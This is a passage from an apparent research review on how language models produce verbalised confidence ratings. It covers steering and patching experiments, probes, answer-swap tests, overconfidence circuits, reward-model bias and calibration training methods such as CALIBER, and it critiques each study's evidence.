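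The researchers call this evaluation automatic, which slightly overstates what the design can show. The prompt's first sentence announces an answer that Gemma gave before, which might already encourage Gemma to judge it. Gemma was also rereading the answer rather than writing it. The researchers reply that the activations would be the same either way, but that is true only if all the earlier text is the same. It was not, because the prompt that originally produced the answers opened with the confidence instructions.

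### Changing the activations

The first experiment used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs to see how its output changes. To find a pattern for confidence, the researchers took 25 questions that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the pattern cannot simply encode the difference between right and wrong answers.

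Adding the pattern at the newline raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting the pattern lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the newline, or at the colon before the answer, where Gemma predicts the answer's first token. We would expect steering to work in earlier layers at the newline than at the final colon if Gemma has an evaluation ready at the newline and passes it on to the final colon. If Gemma computed its confidence only at the final colon, steering at the newline should have no effect.

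Steering shows that the newline can influence the rating, but the added pattern is artificial. Patching instead copies the model's own activations from one run into another. The researchers first blanked out the answer by replacing its tokens with averages, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single token in a single layer. Restoring the newline at layer 25 brought back 24% of the lost confidence, and restoring the next token brought back none. In a converse test, overwriting the newline's activations with an average disrupted some ratings.

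The researchers expected a partial recovery because the blanked answer still affected every other token. They think the stored evaluation is the main source of the rating, though other mechanisms may contribute. A recovery of 24% is compatible with that view but doesn't establish it.

The newline might also carry the content of the answer instead of a judgement about it. To check, the researchers swapped the newline's activations between questions. Inserting activations from a question with a low rating into a run with a high rating lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings brought in just as much content from another question, but they didn't shift the confidence in this way. This is the most convincing evidence from the Gemma experiments that the newline holds something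 specific to confidence.

### Tracing the route to the rating

Attention blocking stops one token from attending directly to another. In the full prompt, blocking the final colon's attention to the newline had no effect, probably because information could still reach the colon through the instructions between them, which are more than a hundred tokens long. The researchers therefore wrote a short prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9 almost immediately after the answer.

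| Prompt | Link removed | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Final colon to newline | About 21% |
| Short | Final colon to question and answer | About 10% |
| Short | Final colon to the token after the newline (control) | About 10% |
| Short | Newline to answer | About 20% |
| Full | All later tokens to newline | 20% |
| Full | All later tokens to answer | 70% |
| Full | All later tokens except the newline to answer | 40% |

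In the short prompt, the newline drew on the answer in layers 22 to 28, and the colon drew on the newline in layers 30 to 36, which matches the order found with steering. The effect is fairly small, though. Removing the link to the newline changed just over 20% of ratings, compared with about 10% in the control, so the link accounts for a difference of roughly 11 percentage points.

Removing the colon's links to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, and the researchers conclude that Gemma does not compute its confidence on request. Their evidence is good for the final colon, but the instruction tokens also come after the answer and can draw on it. When the newline was the only later token still linked to the answer in the full prompt, 40% of ratings changed, so a good deal of the information normally reaches the rating by other routes. Some of it could come from an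 evaluation that Gemma makes while processing the instructions.

### More than token probabilities

The researchers used linear probes to find out what information the newline contains. A linear probe predicts a quantity such as the stated confidence from a weighted sum of a token's activations. If the probe predicts accurately on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. For instance, probes detected information about confidence even at tokens where steering had no effect.

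Across 3,000 questions, six measures of the answer's token probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. Adding activations at the newline explained a further 38%, so Gemma's rating can't be a simple restatement of these probabilities.

The comparison gives the activations an advantage, because they consist of thousands of values and can reflect the topic of the question or the type of answer as well as any evaluation. Token probabilities also depend on wording, and none of the six measures adds up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing. A measure that did, as semantic entropy does, might explain more than 10%. The result counts against the simplest first-order account, but Gemma's confidence could still follow the probability of an answer's meaning.

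### A real evaluation can be a poor one

Gemma's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability. The internal evaluation therefore made stated confidence no better at finding errors than token probability, which does not use that evaluation.

A confidence rating can come from an internal judgement of the answer and still be too high, because that judgement can be biased. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models became more confident in an answer when they could see that they had already chosen it, although they had learned nothing new.

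Gemma's modest score is not unusual for ratings given without a chain of thought. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller non-reasoning model, scored 0.65 with the same kind of prompt, close to R1-32B's 0.66 on factual questions. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ, but it suggests that R1-32B's confidence after a short answer was about as informative as other models'.

### The reasoning model Magistral Small

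Most of these tests suppressed chain of thought, so they provide limited evidence about reasoning models. The researchers therefore repeated several of them on Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral AI. Magistral reasoned for up to 1,024 tokens before answering. The researchers then showed it the reasoning and answer in a second prompt and asked it to rate its confidence. It chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time.

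The patching result also held in Magistral. After the researchers blanked out the question, the reasoning and the answer, restoring the newline recovered a substantial part of the confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Swaps also moved the ratings, mainly upwards, perhaps because few of Magistral's ratings were low. But overwriting the newline with an average had no effect, unlike in Gemma. Probes found that information about the coming rating built up during the reasoning, and that the last reasoning token held about as much of it as the newline. Magistral could apparently still get this information from the reasoning when the newline was overwritten.

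This information is in the activations before the model is prompted for a rating, and the first prompt, unlike Podolak and Verma's, didn't mention confidence. Both facts fit the internal-readout view. The information also grows as the chain gets longer, which fits the self-sampling view that the model bases its estimate on what it has written. *The Value Axis* (2026) offers a third reading, that stored confidence may be part of a more general representation of whether the model is on the right track.

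The probes can't distinguish between these readings. They predict the rating that Magistral will give later, and under every reading, text near the final answer should predict that rating better than earlier text does. A more informative test would be to delete the rejected alternatives from the chain, keep everything else, and check whether the signal at the newline changes.

### Catching errors and declining to answer

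If a model has a separate evaluation of its answers, it should be able to reject some of its own mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to 7,227 TriviaQA questions and asked whether each was correct. Gemma labelled 98% of its correct answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. When it then answered the questions again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

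The confidence Gemma had stated earlier predicted which of its wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.737), while token probabilities did not (0.481). This difference is better evidence for a second signal than the argument by Kumaran and colleagues that a first-order system could never reject its own answer, since it picked the most probable one. That argument is too strong for open questions, where the most probable answer may have a probability of only 20% and a system could reject it for that reason.

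The newline's activations also held information that Gemma's stated confidence did not convey. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new answer was right about a third of the time. Gemma's stated confidence was nearly useless for predicting which new answers would be right, while a probe on the newline's activations predicted this slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.614. Restoring the newline's activations after blanking out the answer brought back about 74% of Gemma's ability to detect errors. Overwriting only the newline's activations did not reduce this ability, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

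Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models act on their confidence. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four options and then with a fifth for declining to answer. In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict when the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. Gemma, the only model they steered, declined 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

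The steering result is less direct than it appears, because the pattern the researchers used probably included a push for or against declining itself. They derived it from questions that differed in how strongly Gemma preferred its best option to declining. They acknowledge that their findings as a whole fit a second-order account but don't rule out others.

### Commitment or correctness

In all these studies, stated confidence predicts the model's later behaviour rather well, and better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026) measured this difference in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Eight models, four of them reasoning models, answered questions and rated their confidence. They learned only afterwards that they could commit to the answer or withdraw it. The AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for predicting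 this decision than for predicting whether the answer was correct. Among the reasoning models, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test set.

The gap could have a trivial cause, because if a model withdraws every answer it rates below 70%, its ratings predict the decision perfectly, however poorly they track correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could explain. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). This suggests that the ratings partly reflect the model's readiness to keep an answer, which has little to do with whether the answer is right. The evidence is weaker for reasoning models, where the probability of the answer token is a poor measure of how uncertain the model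 was over the whole chain.

The activations show a similar imbalance. In Gemma 4 31B, probes just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66. The directions in activation space that the two probes used were almost at right angles. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, also found nearly right angles between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence in three families of smaller models. They conclude that models contain good information about their accuracy but fail to use it when they state a number. The gap between 0.94 and 0.66 is stronger evidence than the angles, which are weak evidence on their own. Most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, and two probes can pick up related information from different activations.

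On this reading, a stated 95% can reflect something real inside the model and still mislead users. They take it as the chance that the answer is right, but it mostly indicates that the model will keep that answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) supports this reading, tracing inflated confidence to a circuit that responds to the answer a model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

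## The view that verbalised confidence is mostly a habit of stating high numbers

On the learned-habit view, a model states high confidence mostly because it has learned to write a number like "95%" after almost any answer. It can do this without writing out alternative answers or internally evaluating the one it gave. The model may still hold information about its own correctness, but that information has little effect on the number. If this view is right, the stated confidence should barely change when someone replaces the model's answer with a different one, and the same parts of the network should raise the number whatever the subject.

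### Swapping the answer

In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) ran the replacement test on two non-reasoning models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model a question with an answer already filled in and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible confidence rating. Then they swapped in a different answer and compared the two sets of probabilities. For TriviaQA, they sampled up to 30 answers from the model and removed duplicates. For MMLU and the logic problems in LogiQA, they used the listed options.

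They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the distributions over ratings after the two answers, and M is the average of P and Q, then

JSD = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

where H is Shannon entropy, the same quantity that semantic entropy uses. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they have no rating in common. Seo and colleagues counted distributions as similar when the divergence was 0.1 or less. The pairs clustered near zero, with a long tail of pairs that differed more. The researchers call this answer-independence, meaning that the model fails to base its confidence on its own answer.

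The 0.1 threshold is generous enough that large changes in confidence can fall below it. Suppose a model rates its confidence from 0 to 9. After one answer, it writes 9 with a probability of 90% and 5 with a probability of 10%. After another, the probabilities are 55% for 9 and 45% for 5. Its average confidence has fallen from 96% to 80%, but the divergence is only 0.08. The cluster near zero is therefore better evidence than the share of pairs below the threshold.

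Paraphrases could also make the divergence small, because removing duplicates still leaves "Cambridge" and "It's in Cambridge" as two answers that should get the same rating. This is a fair objection to the TriviaQA result, but it doesn't apply to the multiple-choice sets, where the options differ in meaning. There was also little change between correct answers and sampled wrong ones.

Similar ratings for rival answers aren't always a mistake, either. A model that finds Cambridge and Oxford equally likely could reasonably give each 50%, but not 90%, since at most one is right. The result matters because the ratings were high as well as similar, for right and wrong answers alike. In a further test, the researchers replaced the answer with padding tokens, which carry no meaning. Llama on TriviaQA, and a third model, Mistral 7B, on LogiQA, still put most of their probability on high ratings.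 This looks very much like a habit, although padding in the middle of a reply is unusual input and may have odd effects of its own.

Answer-independence can't explain overconfidence by itself. A model could ignore its answer and still be well calibrated by judging how hard the question is, and the P(IK) measure of Kadavath and colleagues shows how informative the question alone can be. Gemma 2's stated confidence on TriviaQA had an AUROC of only 0.527, so it barely reflected the difficulty of the question either. That is closer to a plain habit of writing high numbers than to the specific fault Seo and colleagues diagnose.

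### Training the number to depend on the answer

Seo and colleagues then trained the models to make confidence depend on the answer. They took TriviaQA questions that the model answered correctly and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. For example, for the London station with the most platforms, they paired the correct answer, London Waterloo, with London Victoria. This gave about 1,000 pairs for Gemma. One part of the training objective preserved the model's ability to answer. The other parts pushed the two rating distributions apart, required higher average confidence for the correct answer, and made the two averages add up to 1.

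| Gemma 2 9B | Measure | Before training | Trained on answer pairs | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | ECE | 0.219 | 0.062 | 0.057 |
| | AUROC | 0.527 | 0.774 | 0.827 |
| MMLU | ECE | 0.210 | 0.056 | 0.110 |
| | AUROC | 0.501 | 0.659 | 0.757 |
| LogiQA | ECE | 0.391 | 0.119 | 0.184 |
| | AUROC | 0.509 | 0.578 | 0.714 |

Accuracy barely moved, so the gains come from changes in the confidence ratings. A thousand quiz questions can't have taught Gemma which of its answers to thousands of other questions were right. Gemma must already have had some information about which were right, and the training connected that information to the confidence it states. This counts against the strongest form of the learned-habit view, in which the model has no such information to report. It fits the milder form, in which the model has the information but states high numbers out of habit.

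The researchers conclude that models are overconfident mainly because their stated confidence depends too little on the answer they gave. Their best evidence is a version of the training that kept only the first two parts of the objective. It required the two distributions to differ but didn't specify which answer should get the higher rating, and it still cut Gemma's ECE on TriviaQA to 0.086. However, reducing overconfidence this way doesn't establish what caused it. ConfTuner, an earlier method, trains the stated number against whether the answer was right and has no special term for answer dependence. It gave better AUROCs than the answer pairs did for Gemma and Mistral on all three datasets, but worse ones for Llama.

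On SciQ, science questions that the models answer with more than 90% accuracy, the training worsened Gemma's calibration, raising ECE from 0.049 to 0.142. Accuracy that high leaves less than 10 points of room for overconfidence, so a gap of 14 points must mean that Gemma had become underconfident. Half of the answers in its training were wrong, which may have led it to overestimate its error rate.

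### Weak dependence or none

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* seems to contradict the claim that stated confidence doesn't depend on the answer, because it finds that Gemma 3 27B bases its stated confidence on the answer tokens. Blanking out the answer dropped Gemma's rating to the lowest class, whereas Llama's rating stayed high when padding replaced the answer.

Model size may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt only asks for a percentage. The models in *ADVICE* fall in that range, while Gemma 3 27B is larger. But the Gemma experiments also worked on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is smaller than Gemma 2 9B.

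The prompts also differed. Seo and colleagues put the request for a rating before the answer, and the model wrote both in one reply. The Gemma 3 experiments put the request after the answer, usually with more than a hundred tokens of instructions in between, which give the model extra steps to process the answer. Gemma 3 was fairly well calibrated with that prompt, with an ECE of 0.12, but a short version, in which the model had to give a single digit almost at once, still gave an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.68. The length of the instructions therefore explains little, although the position of the request might explain more.

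Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each experiment changed. Blanking out an answer tests whether the rating depends on having an answer at all, while swapping in another plausible answer tests whether it depends on which answer is given. A model's ratings could change a lot in the first test and hardly at all in the second. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) measured the second effect by asking models to rate answers that the researchers supplied. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reference answer got only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question, a small difference whose margin of error (0.050 to 0.062) excludes zero. On questions the model had got wrong, its own wrong answer got 0.044 more than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the reference answer.

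Some models do much better than this. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had two model families answer 100 TriviaQA questions and state their confidence in each answer. After correcting errors in the test set, they found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. These are based on only nine and eight wrong answers, so the exact values are uncertain, but a model that wrote high numbers purely from habit would score about 0.5. The strength of the habit must therefore vary a good deal between models.

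### Components that raise the number

If models state high confidence out of habit, some parts of the network must produce that habit. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Tianyi Zhao and four colleagues at the University of Virginia searched for these parts in two non-reasoning models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered a factual question and, in a second turn, rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

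The search had four steps:

1. The researchers measured how strongly the model leaned towards a high rating. They took the raw scores (logits) that it gave to six high ratings, from 70 to 99, averaged them, and subtracted the average for six low ratings, from 0 to 30.
2. For each question the model had got wrong, they replaced its answer with the correct one and measured the lean again.
3. They kept the questions on which the correct answer sharply lowered the lean.
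4. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference, from how far its signal changed and how sensitive the lean was to that signal.

In Qwen, the 3,000 most important connections were less than 0.6% of the total. Keeping only the top 3,000 preserved at least 70% of the signal in both models, and removing them eliminated 74 to 79% of it on PopQA and NQOpen, two sets of short factual questions. The important components were mostly in the middle and late layers. Eight of Qwen's top ten components on PopQA were also in the top ten on NQOpen and on MMLU, as one would expect from a general habit.

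Because of the third step, the 74 to 79% describes the signal only on the selected questions and can't be read as a share of overconfidence in general. The researchers chose questions on which Qwen, strangely, became less confident when the correct answer replaced its wrong one. On other questions the correct answer raised confidence, and a separate search there found a circuit that shared none of the first one's top ten components. So Qwen also has machinery that favours the correct answer over its own wrong one on some questions.

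The researchers tested whether the circuit responds to correctness. For one question, the model had given Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect". They substituted the correct "politician", the equivalent "political leader", the wrong but plausible "priest" and the absurd "board game". Averaged over many questions, the four kinds of substitution lowered the lean by nearly the same amount (8.50, 8.24, 7.71 and 8.68 respectively). The circuit apparently raises confidence in whatever the model has said, true or false. Selection probably accounts for part of this, because the third step favours questions on which the original answer had an unusually high rating, so almost any replacement would lower it.

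*Wired for Overconfidence* cites the *ADVICE* result as consistent with its own, and in both the confidence rating is insensitive to whether the answer is correct. The results differ on whether the rating depends on the answer. In *ADVICE*, swapping answers changed almost nothing, while on the selected questions in *Wired for Overconfidence*, a swap changed the lean a great deal. The small preference for a model's own wrong answers in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* suggests that the circuit is real but has a much weaker effect on ordinary questions.

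Zhao and colleagues then weakened the ten most important components while the model stated its confidence, by subtracting part of the pattern that distinguished the original answers from the replacements. They tested this on all questions, including those outside the selected group. On PopQA, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.647 to 0.068 in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. The gains on MMLU were smaller, at most 33% for Qwen2.5-3B and 57% for Llama.

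These are large improvements in calibration, but simply lowering the numbers can do as much. Platt scaling, a standard formula that remaps the stated numbers using a set of answers marked right or wrong, brought Llama's ECE on PopQA down to 0.008 without changing the network. The intervention shows that these components help set the level of confidence. Because the study reports no AUROC, it provides little evidence about whether the stated numbers could reflect better information.

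### Accuracy information that the number leaves out

Some of the evidence that models hold unused information about their accuracy comes from Miao and Ungar. They had models of 7 to 8 billion parameters attempt each question 50 times and used the share of correct attempts as the model's accuracy on that question. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted this accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.80 in Qwen2.5-7B. Another probe, which predicted the confidence the model would state, relied on a direction almost at right angles to the first.

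The angle is weak evidence by itself, but in a more demanding test Miao and Ungar removed from the activations the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. A new probe still predicted stated confidence with 96 to 99% of the earlier success. Almost everything that predicted stated confidence was therefore separate from what predicted accuracy, which fits the learned-habit view. Both probes concern only the question, though, so the result doesn't cover any judgement the model forms about a particular answer after writing it.

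Miao and Ungar also report a "reasoning contamination effect", in which solving a problem and rating confidence together makes the mismatch worse. They measured the cosine similarity between the directions for confidence and accuracy, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. High stated confidence then went with a pattern typical of questions the model tends to get wrong.

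The name overstates what the experiment shows. The joint prompt tells the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem, and Miao and Ungar took the activations from the end of the prompt. The model hadn't yet written any reasoning, so reasoning can't have contaminated them. The difference was that the prompt told the model it would have to solve a problem. That may well interfere with self-assessment, and Miao and Ungar found that steering confidence during joint responses also damaged accuracy. But the experiment provides no evidence about reasoning models that state their confidence after a long chain of thought.

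The two extreme values also come from different layers, 21 and 15. The +0.26 fits poorly with the claim that the confidence and accuracy directions are at right angles. Miao and Ungar computed these directions by subtracting average activations, as in the steering experiments on Gemma 3, and by that method the two directions overlap slightly when the model only rates itself.

### Numbers and words

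A habit of stating high numbers might affect numbers more than words. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason, with its reasoning switched off. They used 450 short logical stories. In one, someone has hidden a stamp in a yellow, a white or a black case. If the story rules out the white and black cases, the stamp is in the yellow one, but if it rules out only the black case, the stamp might be in the yellow one.

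The model reported its uncertainty in three formats: completing a sentence about the stamp, answering with the option to say "I don't know", or rating its confidence from 1 to 5. When the story left the answer open, the model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when completing the sentence, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when rating its confidence.

The 80% figure is probably too harsh. The numeric prompt gives the model no answer to rate and asks only how confident it is about "the answer to the yes/no question". A model that has worked out that nobody can tell where the stamp is could reasonably give that conclusion a 5. The researchers also counted only a 5 as certain, so the result depends heavily on how the model uses that one rating.

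Mazzaccara and colleagues' second experiment is more informative. They used transcoders, which replace parts of the network with simpler versions that split its activity into separate features, and identified 20 features that pushed the model towards words such as "might". When they switched these off, correct expressions of uncertainty fell from 99% to zero. Switching off the 20 main features for certainty changed nothing. They conclude that the model expresses certainty by default unless a small group of features overrides it.

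Tripling the strength of the uncertainty features corrected about 94% of the wrongly certain sentences and 30 of the 82 failures to abstain. It corrected only 1 of the 241 wrong ratings, because the model had put an average probability of 95% on the digit 5. A change that turned "is" into "might" thus left the number unchanged. This is the most direct sign in these studies of a habit specific to numbers. However, part of the contrast comes from the study's design, because the researchers had chosen the features for their effect on words.

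Hedging is not a reliable guide to correctness in ordinary replies either. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined answers given without any question about confidence, and 75.3% of the wrong ones contained no hedge. Hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56. R1-32B's stated percentages had the same AUROC when the model answered the full mix of factual and mathematical questions without reasoning.

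### Human text and preference training

The habit may come partly from training text, where confident wording doesn't reliably accompany correct statements. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) added phrases expressing certainty or uncertainty to trivia questions and found that models answered less accurately after high-certainty phrases than after low-certainty ones. Its analysis of popular training data suggested possible sources of this behaviour.

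Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace stated confidence to particular training texts. They worked mainly with OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. For each test question, they retrieved ten texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability and the model's reply. They estimated each text's influence by checking whether training on it would adjust the model in the same direction as training on the stated confidence. They then compared every text in the first group with every text in the second, and divided the number of comparisons in which the first group's text had more influence by the number in which the second group's did. A ratio below 1 means that generic talk of confidence had more influence than texts about the subject.

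The ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B and 1.42 for OLMo2-7B, so only the larger model fits the learned-habit view. The ratios hardly changed, to 0.75 and 1.41, when Xia and colleagues left the stated number out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the method picks up the influence of the prompt's wording and reveals little about why a model wrote 0.95 instead of 0.6.

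The evidence for preference training is stronger. In the usual procedure, people choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used common-sense questions to compare two models before and after this training. The models' confidence ratings were spread over the scale before training and clustered at the top afterwards.

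To find out why language models overstate their confidence, Leng and colleagues attached random confidence scores to existing responses. The reward models they tested rated a response higher when its score was 7 to 10 than when the same response had a score of 0 to 3, even if people had rejected that response. Preference data seldom contains stated confidence, so this bias probably comes from a more general tendency to reward assertive text. The researchers then corrected the bias in a reward model and used it to train a language model. That model was better calibrated than one trained on the same prompts with the ordinary reward model. Because only the reward model differed, this is good causal evidence that its bias contributes to overconfidence.

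The bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, four of them at or near the top of a standard ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When the hedge came before the correct answer, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues didn't train language models with these reward models, so the size of the effect on stated confidence is unknown.

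Miao and Ungar's figures support the same conclusion. Without steering, their base models, which had learned only to continue text, stated average confidences between about 45% and 67%. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama averaged 88%, while Mistral's stayed at 63%. These averages depend on the set-up, though. In another of their experiments, also without steering, base Llama averaged 18.7% on MMLU instead of 48.5%. Instruction tuning also trains models to imitate example replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on preferences.

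This explanation fits R1-32B less well. Its developers trained it only to imitate sample texts, so a reward model's bias could have reached it only indirectly, through those texts or through the Qwen model it started from. The experiments on answer swaps, circuits, accuracy directions and logical stories also measured confidence without a chain of thought. They help to explain why R1-32B's percentages were so poor when it gave them straight after a short answer, but a fixed habit doesn't explain why reasoning improved them on factual questions.

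## Whether giving the answer first causes the overconfidence

Under answer-then-confidence prompting, a model commits to an answer without any reasoning and before it states its confidence. Either condition could make the stated confidence too high. Podolak and Verma varied only the reasoning. R1-32B gave its answer before its confidence at every token budget, so their results don't show whether the order contributes to overconfidence. Testing this would require comparing the confidence the same model states before and after its answer, with the same amount of reasoning in both cases.

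### Early and late confidence should have the same average

As Finlay and colleagues define them, the early number depends only on the question x, while the late number also takes in the chain of thought z and the answer y. If we average the ideal late number over all the chains and answers the model might produce, we get the ideal early number back:

P(correct | x) = E[P(correct | x, z, y) | x]

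A good confidence estimate given after the answer should therefore be higher than the early estimate on some attempts and lower on others. Over many questions, the early and late averages should both equal the model's accuracy. If average confidence rises after the model answers and ends above accuracy, giving the answer has probably inflated it.

### Training a model to state both numbers

Finlay and colleagues built their training method, CALIBER, around this distinction. They trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to write a confidence number, then a chain of thought and an answer, and then a second confidence number. In training, the models made 32 attempts at each of 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They earned more reward the closer the first number was to the share of the 32 attempts that succeeded, and the closer the second was to 1 if that attempt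 was right or to 0 if it was wrong. Both rewards used squared error. Training also rewarded correct answers and use of the required format.

The early confidence number was hard to train. All attempts at a question share the same target for this number, so its reward varies little between attempts and the other rewards outweigh it. When the researchers trained everything together from the start, the early numbers narrowed to a handful of values. They therefore trained the early number alone for the first 400 of 500 steps in the smaller model and the first 100 in the larger one.

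They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods, all trained on the same data. The table gives results on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, using CALIBER's late number.

| What the training rewarded | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| Right answers, no confidence reward | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
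| Early number matching the success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Late number matching the success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| Late number matching this answer's correctness | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| Both numbers (CALIBER) | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER had the best calibration at both model sizes, and its accuracy was less than two points below that of training that rewarded only right answers. The researchers picked each method's best checkpoint on these same 1,000 problems, which makes all the methods look better than they are. On other subjects, CALIBER had the lowest ECE of any method on GPQA and TriviaQA at both sizes, but another method had a lower ECE on SimpleQA at 30 billion parameters.

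The two methods that rewarded confidence that matched the success rate differ only in whether the number comes before or after the answer, so comparing them helps show the effect of order. The late number had the better AUROC at both model sizes on all four test sets. On TriviaQA, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.840 with the late number and 0.606 with the early one. The late number also had the lower ECE in five of the eight comparisons and the same ECE in one, and its ECE was higher only on mathematics. These results show no sign that answering first makes a model's confidence worse. But the early number in this study comes before the reasoning as well as the answer, and in the larger model it had become almost constant, so the comparison isn't a clean test of order.

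The test described above can be done using the overall average confidence for CALIBER itself. Finlay and colleagues report mean confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so the overall averages have to be calculated by weighting those means by accuracy.

| Model and test set | Accuracy | Average early number | Average late number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78% | 75% | 77% |
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 52% | 43% |
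| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 59% | 71% |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 37% | 35% |
| 30B, mathematics | 82% | 93% | 83% |
| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 89% | 59% |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 89% | 68% |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 88% | 45% |

Only the smaller model on TriviaQA behaves as if answering inflated its confidence, which rises 12 points and ends 8 points above accuracy. In six of the eight rows, confidence falls after the model has reasoned and answered. The large falls in the 30-billion-parameter model are weak evidence, because its initial confidence was probably just badly trained. It was 11 points too high even on the kind of problem the model had trained on.

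Finlay and colleagues argue that each number needs the target that matches its position. When they tested this by swapping the targets, ECE rose on all three non-mathematical sets for both model sizes. In mathematics, the swap raised ECE from 0.022 to 0.087 for the larger model but lowered it slightly for the smaller one, from 0.028 to 0.024.

The argument holds better for the late number than for the early one. For a number stated before the attempt, the squared error against a single outcome is still smallest, on average, when the number equals the success rate. Rewarding the early number against one attempt therefore adds noise but still trains the model towards the success rate. Rewarding the late number against the success rate trains the wrong behaviour, because the model then earns almost no extra reward for detecting that this particular attempt went badly. The swapped run also used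 400 steps for its first stage, which matches CALIBER's schedule for the smaller model but apparently not for the larger one, so the schedule may account for some of the larger model's deficit.

### Confidence before and after working out an answer

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (July 2026) compared early and late confidence ratings from seven models, without training them to state confidence. Two were commercial (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and five were open, with up to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from nine test sets covering factual recall, logic and mathematics.

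Each model received three prompts. The first asked it to consider briefly, without solving the problem, how many steps the solution would take and what could go wrong, and to output only a percentage. The second asked it to solve the problem carefully. The third reminded it that it had already answered and asked for the probability that the answer was correct.

Across 21 comparisons (seven models on three subjects), the late confidence number had the lower ECE in 19 and the higher AUROC in 20. The exceptions were small, apart from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic, where AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Most of the gains were also modest. In the open models, for example, average ECE on mathematics fell from 0.33 to 0.28.

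The reported advantage in mathematics depends heavily on one model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.79. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.03. The open models also gained 0.03 on average, less than the 0.05 they gained on factual questions.

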